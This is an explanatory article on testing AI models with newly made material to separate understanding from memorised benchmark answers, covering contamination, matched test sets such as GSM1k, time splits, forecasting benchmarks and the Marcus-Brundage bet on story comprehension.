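# Testing AI on newly made material to tell understanding from recall

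## What is a fresh test, and what problem does it solve?

A fresh test of an AI model uses material that could not have been in the model's training data. The material might be a novel that came out last month, a mathematics problem whose author has never published it, a company's private code, or a question about next year's inflation. Most AI tests are instead benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, usually public, that researchers give to many models to compare their scores. Language models learn from text on the internet, where these questions also appear, often with their answers. If a model scores 90% on a public benchmark, researchers can't tell from the score alone whether it can do the work the questions call for or had the answers in its training data.

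### How a model comes to hold the answers

A language model is a program trained to predict text, using an enormous body of writing, much of it scraped from the web. The model repeatedly guesses the next word, and after each guess the training procedure adjusts the weights, the billions of numbers that determine the model's behaviour. In a later stage, called post-training, developers add example conversations, worked solutions and practice tasks. Neither stage separates facts worth learning from exam answers that should have stayed secret, so if a question and its answer appear together often enough, the model memorises them.

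The training cutoff is the date after which nothing, or almost nothing, entered a model's training data. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *ForecastBench* that people usually estimate a cutoff from the dates of the pretraining text, that these estimates can be wrong, and that post-training can add later knowledge. If a model's stated cutoff is March, it is therefore safer to assume that the model has not seen a book published in November than one published in April.

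Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close copies in a model's training data. Outsiders can rarely check for it directly because they cannot see the training data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) complain in *Position* that most models also come with no public figures on the overlap between training and test data. Outsiders therefore use the web as a stand-in for the training data. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) search for each test question online and treat an exact or near-exact match as a sign that models have probably been trained on it.

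In the simplest case, test questions enter a model's training data because a benchmark's creators post them in a public repository and a web crawler copies them. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists this route alongside teaching materials, blog posts with solutions, post-training data full of benchmark-like questions, and developers who deliberately add the test to the training data to climb a leaderboard. A model could also pick up an answer that isn't in the benchmark's format. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a search tool for web-sized collections of text, distinguishes pages that contain the question and answer exactly as the benchmark prints them from pages that give the answer in ordinary prose.

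Close copies are harder to catch, because the usual filters look for long runs of identical characters or words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, use the term "semantic duplicate" for a training item that shares no wording with the test item but would teach a model to solve it. In one of their examples, the task in a programming benchmark is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contains code for a function that does the same job, taking a list which may contain other lists and returning all the elements in one. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, count training text as contamination even when it differs from the test question only by a synonym or an added opening sentence, though they report that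 this is still disputed.

A model can also learn about a work without being trained on its text. Reviews, plot summaries, study guides and forum threads can all reveal the murderer in a detective novel. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes a private genetics test with questions based on published case reports. The test never leaked, but the reports were already on the web. Deleting the original questions from the training data does not help much since, as *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues, fragments of solutions and old discussions can still point to the answer. A question can also stop being a fair test over time. "Which gene causes this disease?" is a research problem until somebody finds the gene, and after that any model with the discovery in its training data can answer from memory.

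A model may also have trained on thousands of questions of the same type as those on a test, even if it has never seen the test questions themselves. This is called task contamination. Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, used the term for models that had trained on examples of a kind of task they were supposed to be attempting for the first time. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with school mathematics problems. A model that has seen three may have to reason its way through the fourth, whereas one that has seen 10,000 can answer the next by something like muscle memory.

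Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) argue in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that training a model on the kind of question a test asks is not malpractice, since developers want their models to be good at tasks and models improve through practice. They object to comparing models' scores afterwards, because one model may outscore another only because it has had more practice at that kind of question. This seems right, and it is a reason to distinguish a "contaminated" model, which has seen the test questions themselves, from a "drilled" one, which has practised similar questions.

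### Three pupils

Suppose three pupils each get 18 out of 20 on a chemistry exam. Ada found a copy of the paper the day before, Ben has worked through fifteen years of past papers and knows every type of question the examiners like, and Cleo understands chemistry.

If the school writes a new paper in the old style, Ada's mark falls sharply, while Ben and Cleo get 18 again. To tell Ben and Cleo apart, the examiner has to ask something that no past paper asked, such as why a familiar reaction stalls in a sealed flask. Even that may not distinguish them, because a person can learn a fair amount of chemistry from fifteen years of past papers.

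Ada's method is recall, which for a model means producing an answer stored in its weights. Much of the literature calls this "retrieval", which is confusing because the word also describes a model looking something up during the test. A model with a web browser can find the answer key to a benchmark released long after its training cutoff. Angulo and colleagues distinguish this from anything that happens in training, and treat it as a property of a particular run that the testers have to guard against and report.

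Understanding here means getting answers right by working from the material given, as Cleo does, including where stored answers would not help. This definition doesn't cover whether a machine grasps anything in the way a person does. Nearly any new paper exposes Ada, but Ben is harder to expose because even a question written yesterday may be solvable with published methods. Exposing Ben takes structural novelty, which is the degree to which a new item needs a method or a combination of ideas that published work does not already supply.

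Testers can check whether a model already knows a book or film by asking the questions without supplying the work. The resulting score is the closed-book baseline. Suppose each question has four options, so blind guessing yields 25%. If a model scores 70% without the novel and 85% with it, access to the text added only 15 points, and most of the 85% reflects what the model could answer without the text. For a novel the model has never encountered, the closed-book score should be near 25%.

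A closed-book score can stay high even if the book hasn't leaked, because people write guessable questions. Balepur and colleagues test for this by showing models only the answer options. In one example, the options include styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the can because it is the only drink in the list, or it might work out that the missing question was about recycling. They count only the first strategy as a flaw in the test. So a high closed-book score is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the book leaked.

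### The kinds of fresh material

Fresh material is any text, film, codebase or problem that cannot have been in the model's training data, because it is newer than the training cutoff or was never published. Some projects collect newly published material. *LiveBench* takes questions from recent mathematics competitions, research papers and news articles, and adds more every month. Other projects pay or ask people to write new items, which stay unpublished until the test. A matched twin set is a new set of questions written to match an old public set in form and difficulty, so that any gap between a model's scores on the two sets suggests recall. Testers can also generate items with a program or ask about future events.

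| Kind of material | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Works published after the cutoff | Training on the work, its reviews and its summaries, if the cutoff is accurate | A vague cutoff; early drafts and previews; stock plots and familiar methods. Each new model makes the work older |
| Items commissioned for the test | Training on a public copy of the item, whatever the model's cutoff | Authors who adapt something already in print; published sources that contain the answer; leaks once testing starts |
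| Problems solved but unpublished | Recall of a published solution, with the assurance that a solution exists | Published results close enough to supply the method; drafts and talks; a small supply |
| Matched twin sets | Recall of the old set as an explanation for the new score | Drilling on the question type, which helps on both sets; twins that are harder or easier than the originals |
| Items generated by program | Recall of the particular instance, provided there are enough possible instances | Drilling on the template; tasks too simple or artificial to tell much about real work |
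| Questions about events that have not yet happened | Recall of the answer, for every model and every cutoff | Drilling on similar questions; copying other people's forecasts; luck, and a wait for results |

Angulo and colleagues distinguish five kinds of contamination and argue that keeping a test set private prevents only one, the exposure of the items themselves. A commissioned question can stay secret while the case report that answers it is available in a public journal. They are more hopeful about generated items, and argue that publishing the program that makes the questions also helps against drilled patterns, because anyone can then produce new variants and check whether the score holds up. This works as long as nobody trains on the program's output. A developer could use the program to generate a million practice questions and drill a model on the same patterns.

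Dates also allow a time split, which compares a model's scores on items from before and after its training cutoff. Every design in the table is subject to saturation, the point at which leading models score so high that a test can no longer distinguish them. New questions that are no harder than the old ones don't solve this problem.

### Questions about the future

Future events are ideal test items in one respect, because nobody knows the outcome yet. *ForecastBench* uses such events to test models. Every night a program gathers questions from nine sources. Some come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where people bet on or estimate the chances of events such as an election result. The program writes the others by filling a template from public data, for example whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% over the month's figure. In the original design,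 Karger and colleagues released 1,000 questions every two weeks and gave the teams running models 24 hours to submit probabilities.

The measure is the Brier score, (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

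In the first round, in 2024, superforecasters (people with a long record of accurate forecasts in tournaments) clearly beat the best model. By July 2026 the gap had more or less closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* lists several systems whose accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters', with one from the company Cassi AI at the top. However, the human forecasts date from 2024. Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' work, objects in *Not So Fast* that improving models are being compared with old forecasts from people who worked largely alone.

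Tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus compare AI with more recent human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals finished ahead of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the margin was about 20 points. The blogger Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. It looks safe to say that they equal the best humans, but showing that they beat them still requires the new round of superforecasts that the institute planned for autumn 2026.

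These scores partly measure the ability to read a market price, because forecasters see that price on market questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculated that an entrant who simply submitted the price would score 70.9 on the benchmark's published index, where higher is better and a constant 50% forecast earns 50. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, which is still lower than copying would have scored. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they saw. None demonstrably beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who also had the price, came closest. Using questions whose answers are not yet known therefore guarantees that a model did not recall the outcome, but not that it did much forecasting.

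Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the results, says the benchmark has no risk of training contamination. That is correct for the outcomes, but task contamination remains possible because a developer can train on any number of old questions from the same templates, although in forecasting most people would call that experience rather than contamination. A question also stops being a fresh test on the day it resolves. Researchers who do not want to wait for new questions to resolve often test models on past events and try to keep later information from the models. *AI forecasting in 2026* cautions against trusting the resulting claims of superhuman accuracy, because such backtests are prone to errors and leaks.

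### What a score is evidence for

People run these tests to support capability claims, which state that a model can or cannot do a certain kind of task under stated conditions. How much prior exposure matters depends on the claim. Angulo and colleagues count exposure as contamination only when it lets a model reach the score without using the ability being tested. A pharmacist who asks a model for standard doses wants recall, but recall is no use to a publisher who wants a reader's report on an unpublished manuscript.

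A dangerous-capability claim is a statement that a model can, or cannot, do something that would enable serious harm. An average score on new cases is roughly the right evidence for a customer, who needs a model that works nearly every time, but it may be the wrong evidence for this kind of claim. A model that succeeds in 2% of its attempts to break into a computer system would be useless as a product. But an attacker who can make 50 independent attempts, and can see which one worked, has a chance of 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, of getting in at least once.

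Claims that a model cannot do something are even harder to support. A model's results depend on its harness, the code that prompts it, gives it tools and collects its answers, and on how much time and computing the testers use. Angulo and colleagues argue that unless the testers state their budget for that effort, a claim of inability describes the limits of the harness, not the model. A developer who announces that a model cannot help make a biological weapon should therefore tell the public how hard the testers tried, with which tools and over how many attempts. Fresh questions do not remove that duty, and they can mislead, because a model that fails every new virology problem may still be able to talk someone through a method that has been in print for decades.

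## How do old and new scores show how much was memory?

Suppose a model scores 80% on an old public test and 65% on a new one of the same kind, written after the model's training cutoff. The 15-point drop could come from memory of the old test, harder questions on the new one, or both. Ada, the pupil who found a copy of the chemistry paper, will do worse on a fresh paper, but if that paper is also harder, the other pupils will do worse too.

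To separate memory from difficulty, testers need a comparison group that remembers neither set. It could consist of people who have never seen the questions, or of an older model whose training ended before either set came out. If the comparison group also does worse on the new questions, its fall is an estimate of the extra difficulty, and the testers subtract it from the model's fall. Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences:

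memory estimate = (model's old score − model's new score) − (comparison group's old score − comparison group's new score)

### A worked example

Here are some invented scores, each from 200 independent answers.

| | Old questions | New questions | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 80% | 65% | 15 points |
| Comparison group | 70% | 66% | 4 points |

The memory estimate is 15 − 4, or 11 points. Its margin of error depends on the variance of each of the four scores, p(1 − p)/n, where p is the score and n is the number of answers. The variances add up to about 0.0041. The square root of that is 0.064, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 13 points. The interval runs from −2 to 24, so the testers cannot rule out zero.

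The model's raw fall of 15 points has a narrower interval, about plus or minus 9, which does exclude zero. Skipping the comparison group therefore gives a more precise estimate, but one that combines the effects of memory and difficulty. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 11-point effect, the testers would need roughly 530 answers in each of the four cells. Many tests are far smaller. A single score of 80% on a 30-question exam has a margin of about 14 points either way, and the difference between two such scores has a wider one. It helps if the model and the comparison group answer the same questions, because a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, and a paired analysis can remove some of that noise.

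The formula also assumes that extra difficulty lowers both groups' scores by the same number of points. This fails near the bottom of the scale, where a group that scored 1% on the old questions can drop by at most one point. It can also fail when the comparison group is human, since different things are hard for people and models. For example, models have tended to make more mistakes when the numbers in a sum get larger, even if the sum is otherwise identical.

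### A fall with no leaked answers

The best-known warning against attributing the whole drop in scores to memory is a 2019 paper on image classifiers, programs that name what a picture shows. Researchers compared these programs through the 2010s using ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Benjamin Recht, Ludwig Schmidt and two colleagues built a new test set to match the old one and ran existing classifiers on it. Scores fell, but the ranking of the classifiers held.

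These programs had learned from a separate set of training pictures, so they had not memorised the test pictures as a chatbot might memorise an exam. But researchers had spent years choosing designs by checking them against the same test pictures, which could have favoured designs that happened to suit those pictures. If that had caused most of the fall in scores, the most heavily tuned programs should have lost their lead, but they kept it. The likelier explanation is that the new pictures were slightly harder.

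### Programming contests

With language models, the evidence for memory is much stronger. In March 2023, the engineer Horace He tried GPT-4 on the easiest problems from Codeforces, a site that hosts programming contests. It solved ten out of ten from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. A split like that would almost never happen by chance. He kept difficulty roughly constant by choosing problems that human contestants find easy, so their results served as a rough comparison. But twenty easy problems aren't enough to show how large the effect was overall.

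Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) tested He's observation in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, using over 8,000 Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023. They also used some 840 problems from Project Euler, a site with mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing a program. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both had a stated cutoff of September 2021, which split the problems into old and new. Neither model solved any of the 70-odd Project Euler problems from after the cutoff.

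Besides measuring the fall in scores, Roberts and colleagues counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public code on GitHub, the main site where programmers share their work. They then tested whether the models did better on problems with more copies, after allowing for difficulty. The models did so on problems released before the cutoff, where GPT-4's odds of passing a Codeforces test case rose by 4.5% for each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the count. For problems released after the cutoff, the effect was zero, with a 95% interval of about 1.4% either way.

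This is better evidence of memory than the fall in scores. If popularity predicted success only because programmers share easy or attractive problems more often, it should have kept predicting success after September 2021, and it did not. One weakness is that newer problems had less time to spread across GitHub before the researchers counted them in July 2023. Roberts and colleagues also concede that some unmeasured factor may have influenced both exposure and performance. The Project Euler result is less useful here because the model solved nothing after the cutoff, so we can't tell which of the newer problems were easier for it.

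The models did more than recite. GPT-4 still passed some test cases on new Codeforces problems, and its success fell as problems got harder, for both old and new problems, much as it does for human programmers.

LiveCodeBench made this kind of comparison routine. Its creators keep collecting dated problems from contest sites such as LeetCode, and run each solution against about 18 test cases on average. Users can then look only at problems newer than a given model's cutoff. *Beyond Memorization* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) cites it as having found clear drops in performance at those cutoffs. A running series also lets models with different cutoffs serve as comparison groups for one another. If the problems published in one autumn were unusually hard, every model should do badly on them, whereas if memory is responsible, each model's scores should fall at its own cutoff.

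Comparing programming languages can serve a similar purpose. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) tests GPT-4o on programming tasks from before and after the model's cutoff. GPT-4o solved 52.0% of the earlier tasks and 32.8% of the later ones in Java, and 35.8% and 21.6% in Scala. Its success rate stayed flat in OCaml and Haskell, which have much less public code. If the later tasks were simply harder, the Haskell scores should have fallen too, so the contrast suggests that memory helped with the earlier Java and Scala tasks. But GPT-4o's scores in Haskell and OCaml were low from the start and had less room to fall, so the contrast exaggerates the case for memory by an unknown amount.

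### GSM1k, the matched twin

A time split only works for a test with items from both before and after a model's training cutoff. Every task in SWE-bench Verified, a popular software repair test, is now older than the leading models' cutoffs. For a test like that, someone has to write a set of new items.

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI (2024) did this for GSM8K, a collection of school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. They paid people to write a matching set called GSM1k. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and, without help from a language model, wrote a new one that took a given number of steps to solve. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded it if the two answers differed. The team then dropped more problems so that the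 answers in both sets were similar in size, which left 1,205 of the original 2,108 problems.

The team then checked whether the old and new sets matched. Nineteen people tried to pick the one new problem out of a group of five and succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.07 from the old set and 4.36 from the new one. This suggests the new set may be slightly easier. But with only fourteen people, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from half a problem fewer on the new set to one problem more, so the test can't rule out a mismatch of several per cent.

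Another check used two models whose training data is older than GSM8K, which makes them the comparison group that the formula calls for. But the largest version of GPT-2 got only 0.9% of the old problems and 0.7% of the new ones right, and these scores are too low to show whether the new problems are harder.

The results for stronger models are more reassuring about the match:

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Fall in points |
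|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 |

If GSM1k were much harder than GSM8K, Claude 3 Opus should have lost points too, but it did not. So the drops of six to eight points in other models probably reflect something about those models. The drops are also fairly small. Phi-2 still solved half of the GSM1k problems, which it could not have seen, so most of its GSM8K score was not memory.

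Zhang, Da and colleagues found minimal signs of memorization in the leading models of 2024, but their appendix gives some reason for caution, because a difference of a few points either way can easily come from the way the test is run. They repeated the experiment with a different prompt, which used worked examples from outside GSM8K. The drop in score from GSM8K to the new set grew from 0.5 to 3.5 points for one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro and shrank from 6.2 to 2.3 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL went from scoring 3.1 points higher on the new set to scoring 6.4 points lower. Its GSM8K score was 18.7% with the first prompt and 76.0% with the second, probably because the first prompt left most of its answers in a form that the marking program could not read.

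The team also looked for direct signs of memorisation by measuring the probability each model assigned to the GSM8K test questions, since a model usually assigns a higher probability to text it has trained on. Models that assigned the questions a higher probability tended to have larger falls in score, but the rank correlation was a modest 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the biggest falls although it assigned the questions a fairly low probability. The team suspects that its training on synthetic, step-by-step feedback exposed it to the right chains of reasoning without the questions themselves. The Llemma models assigned the questions a fairly high probability, and their public training data contains a few of them, but they did about as well on the new set as on the old. Zhang, Da and colleagues conclude that contamination explains only part of the gap, and that developers may also have trained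 on similar problems or picked the version of a model that did best on the benchmark.

### Memory that adds nothing to the score

The strongest models may have shown no fall in score because their developers removed GSM8K from the training data, or because the models were good enough to solve the problems without recalling them. Zhang, Da and colleagues think ability is the likelier explanation, because Mistral Large was the only model in the Mistral family with no sign of a fall, and it would be strange for the company to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

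Remembering old answers raises a model's score less when the model can already solve most of the questions. Suppose a model can solve a fraction s of the questions in either set and remembers the answers to a fraction m of the old ones, and that what it remembers is independent of what it can solve. It then scores s on the new set and s + (1 − s)m on the old set, so its score falls by (1 − s)m from old to new. If two models each remember half of the old answers, the one that can solve 40% of the questions falls by 30 points, and the one that can solve 95% falls by 2.5.

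If a model scores the same on the new test as on the old one, that is good evidence that memory did not inflate the old score by much, but weak evidence that the model had never seen the old test.

Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Reasoning*, try to expose the hidden memory by not letting the model work through the problem first. Most models now write several lines of reasoning before they answer, but Lan and colleagues make the model answer at once, for example by starting its reply with the words that introduce the final answer. They then compare its scores on the original questions and on rewritten ones with the same logic but different numbers. In one original problem, Jack has six books in a stack 12 inches thick, at 80 pages to the inch, and the model must find the average number of pages per book, which is 160. The rewritten version has Emily, five notebooks, 15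 inches and 90 pages to the inch, so the answer is 270. Having learned to connect the first story with 160 doesn't help a model answer the second.

They applied this to two mathematics models whose developers had openly trained them on the practice portions of GSM8K and of MATH, a set of competition problems. Without written reasoning, Qwen2.5-Math correctly answered 49.3% of the original MATH questions and 31.3% of the rewritten ones, and DeepSeek-Math answered 37.3% and 20.4%. On GSM1k, which came out after both models' cutoffs, Qwen2.5-Math scored nearly the same on the originals (23.3%) and the rewrites (22.2%). When the models could write out their reasoning as usual, Lan and colleagues found no statistically detectable difference between original and rewritten questions.

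This shows quite convincingly that a model can remember a test without its ordinary score revealing it. The method also works when the model has seen only paraphrases. Lan and colleagues confirmed this by training models on reworded copies of half a benchmark and testing them on both halves. But the method doesn't show how many points of the ordinary score came from memory, and for these models the number may be close to zero.

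It is easy to misread the summary number that they report, which they call contamination confidence. They start from the p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if there were no contamination. For p below about 0.37 they compute

B = 1 / (−e × p × ln p), and then confidence = B / (B + 1)

B is an upper limit on how strongly the data favour contamination, and the second step assumes that contamination was as likely as not beforehand. A p-value of 0.05 gives a confidence of 0.71, and 0.001 gives 0.98. This score is better used to judge whether any memory exists, and the gap to judge how much, because with enough questions even a two-point gap would push the score close to 1. Lan and colleagues, however, present the score as a measure of severity as well as likelihood. The method is also harder to apply to commercial models, because outsiders usually can't turn off a model's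 reasoning and can only ask it not to reason.

### Questions built from new facts and new papers

Memory can also lower a score. For *AntiLeakBench*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024) wrote a program that searches Wikidata, a public database, for facts that changed after a model's cutoff, such as Lionel Messi's move from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami. The program pairs the question of which team Messi plays for with a Wikipedia article that contains the answer, so the model only has to read. It builds questions about changes before the cutoff in the same way.

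Most of the 12 models that Wu and colleagues tested did worse on changes that happened after their cutoffs. GPT-4o-mini's performance held steady up to its October 2023 cutoff and then declined. A multiple-choice version that included the outdated answer as an option shows why. As the facts became more recent, Mistral-Nemo chose the correct option less often (falling from 91.0% to 85.5%) and the outdated one more often (rising from 6.4% to 13.3%).

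Wu and colleagues take the decline as evidence that memory inflated the earlier scores. It probably did, but the outdated answers suggest that memory also lowered the new scores, because facts learned in training mislead a model once they are out of date. A model with no knowledge of Messi would presumably score somewhere in between, so the full decline would overstate the inflation. The study also had no comparison group. Bad questions are unlikely to explain the decline, though, because people who checked a sample judged over 96% of the answers correct.

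Liang, Yu and colleagues report much larger gaps in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?* Their system, ArxivRoll, makes a new private test every six months from recent papers on the preprint site arXiv, and publishes the test after using it. The tasks are to put shuffled sentences in order, fill gaps with the right sentences and pick the sentence that comes next. They compare each model's score on public benchmarks, P, with its score on private ones, R, in the same subject. The core of their "rugged score" is 2(P − R)/(P + R), the gap divided by the average of the two scores. A model that scored 80% on public benchmarks and 25% on private ones would get 1.05. The highest figure in their results is 1.41, for Qwen2.5-72B, and they describe values like this as overestimation of more than 100%.

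The formula treats any gap as a sign of cheating or overtraining, but the two tests here involve different tasks. A model could legitimately be good at answering school mathematics questions and poor at reordering the sentences of a mathematics paper. Some of the private scores also look like the result of faults in the test setup. On computer science papers, Qwen3-8B scored 31.0% on the sentence-ordering task, while the larger Qwen3-14B scored 4.7% and Phi-4-Reasoning scored 2.0%. The example that Liang and colleagues print has four options, so random guessing should score about 25%. They limited each answer to 50 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and a model that reasons in writing first would often run out of tokens before it answered. The rugged score is therefore weak evidence of how much any of these models remembered.

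Zhang, Dev and colleagues also started from arXiv papers and found no significant decline in any model's scores around its cutoff. They used two OpenAI models to turn theorems into questions with a single definite answer, and discarded those that needed fewer than six steps of reasoning. This left 1,643 questions in mathematics and physics, drawn from 20,277 papers dated May 2023 to June 2025. They tested eight models, two from each of four developers, with cutoffs between October 2023 and January 2025. Some models did better on questions from the later papers.

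This study could easily have missed a fall of four or five points in one model. The questions average about 63 a month, so if they are evenly spread, there are about 380 in the six months on each side of a cutoff. For a model that scores around 50%, the difference between the two periods is then uncertain by about 7 points either way. The study would still have detected a fall as large as GPT-4o's in Java, and a large general effect is unlikely because eight models showed no clear fall.

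### Why the results disagree

Zhang, Dev and colleagues suggest that their questions are hard to answer from memory because they require several steps of reasoning, whereas earlier studies took questions directly from public sources. This may be part of the reason. But one of their published examples asks for an explicit bound that the theorem in the source paper states, so a model that remembered the paper could copy the answer without reasoning. They also compared their results with other people's studies, which used different models and subjects. A better comparison would test the same models on both the original theorem and the rewritten question.

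A simpler explanation is that some material is repeated more often in the training data. Contestants' solutions to a Codeforces problem go online after each contest and then spread across GitHub, and Roberts and colleagues found that GPT-4 did better on problems with more copies there. A theorem in a specialist preprint may appear in the training data only a few times. Models may have memorized very little of it, which would leave little recall for the rewriting to prevent.

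The models differ as well. GPT-4 in early 2023 failed many contest problems it had not seen, so memory could raise its score a lot. The 2025 models in the arXiv study were stronger reasoners, but by the algebra above, strong reasoning hides the effect of memory only when a model can solve most of the questions anyway, and research-level questions may not have been that easy for them.

Wu and colleagues object that a problem which appears on LeetCode after the training cutoff may draw on knowledge that existed before it. Spiesberger and colleagues make a related point about semantic duplicates, which are training items from which a model can learn to solve a test item even though the wording differs. If a new question has older duplicates in the training data, the model can do well on questions from both before and after the cutoff. Comparing the two scores then shows no contamination, even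 though recall, or something close to it, raised both.

### When the cutoff is uncertain

Comparing old and new scores depends on knowing whether each question came before or after the model's training cutoff. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training included a small amount of data from after its official cutoff, and Roberts and colleagues suspect the same of GPT-3.5. They found a faint sign of this. The number of copies of a problem on GitHub still slightly predicted GPT-3.5's success on problems from after its September 2021 cutoff, though the effect fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Zhang, Dev and colleagues took the cutoffs for their eight models from a list compiled by someone else.

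The last months before a cutoff also complicate the comparison. Scores for some of the models Wu and colleagues tested began to decline before the official cutoff, probably because articles about an event take time to accumulate on the web. A model whose data ends in September may have been trained on a great deal about January but very little about August.

Mistakes of this kind usually make the effect of memory look smaller than it is. Suppose memory raises a model's score by 20 points on questions it has seen. If the model has seen a quarter of the "new" questions and has not seen a quarter of the "old" ones, the measured drop shrinks from 20 points to 10. Testers can reduce the problem by leaving out questions from a few months on either side of the official cutoff date, though this leaves a smaller sample. They can also use the point at which scores fall to check whether a developer's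 stated cutoff is plausible, as Roberts and colleagues propose.

### Are rankings more reliable than scores?

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, thinks researchers have been wrong to focus on accuracy figures. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an article for the institute, he argues that these figures do not carry over from one dataset to another, even when the datasets are similar, but that the models' ranking usually does. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes him as the author of a new book on benchmarks and says he considers them broken but fixable.

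His evidence comes mainly from image classifiers. Popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, as they do on ImageNet. Researchers also built a dataset called ImageNot from messy web pictures, matching ImageNet in size but otherwise making it as different as they could. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. If this held for language models, contamination would matter much less, because the ranking would stay the same if every model's score fell by ten points.

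Hardt does not claim that language models keep their rankings on new tests. The model designs in the ImageNot experiment were all trained on the same images, whereas each language model has had its own training data, and one may have been trained for the test far more than another. GSM1k has a clear example of this. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B beat Claude 3 Opus by 82.6% to 80.2% on the old GSM8K problems but lost by 75.4% to 82.4% on the new ones.

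Hardt favours giving every model the same preparation. Before the test, researchers train each model further on the same set of practice questions, so that models already trained on similar questions gain little and the others catch up. This addresses what Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, including Hardt, call training on the test task. It helps less when a model has memorised the actual answers, and outsiders often lack the access they need to train the model. Rankings that combine many tests are also sensitive to which models are included, and adding a few weak ones can change the order at the top.

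A sound ranking can help a customer choose between two models. But a customer who needs to know whether a model can do a particular job needs its absolute score, because even the top-ranked model may fail at it.

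## Can models follow novels and films they have not read about?

In December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage agreed the terms of a bet about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. Marcus is a scientist and author known for his scepticism about generative AI, and Brundage is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. The bet, set out in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, depends on ten tasks rather than on rankings. If AI systems can do at least eight of them, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If they can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. In an ordinary bet at those odds, a person on Brundage's side would need about a 91% chance of winning to break even.

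Two of the tasks are about stories. One is to watch a mainstream film that the system has not seen, follow the plot twists, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers or inventions, and explain what the characters want and how that changes. The other is to read new mainstream novels and reliably answer the same sort of questions, including questions about what the text only implies. The system must do both "without reading reviews etc".

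A person can meet that condition by not reading the reviews, but a model may already have trained on them. The judges would therefore need a film or novel released after the model's training cutoff, and would have to turn off the model's web access.

Stories have several advantages as test material. The author made up the facts, so a model can't get them from general knowledge, and the answer to a question may depend on two remarks 300 pages apart. Ordinary readers can do the task without special training, so testers can compare a model's score with a human one. But a model may know the plot of a popular novel from reviews and summaries alone.

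### Where the bet stands

Marcus (2026) wrote on September 2, in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, that the number of tasks AI had solved still looked to be "approximately zero", but he did not go through them one by one. That count looks too low, because AI systems can now do at least one of the tasks, converting published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, even when the proofs are very long. However, a footnote to the bet requires success on 20 papers out of 20, from different areas of mathematics.

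In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor reviewed Marcus's earlier forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. Taylor judged it correct, but thought AI could "perhaps" pass the reading task. The collection also includes Brundage's rough 2025 forecast that AI would be clearly superhuman in most respects by the end of 2027.

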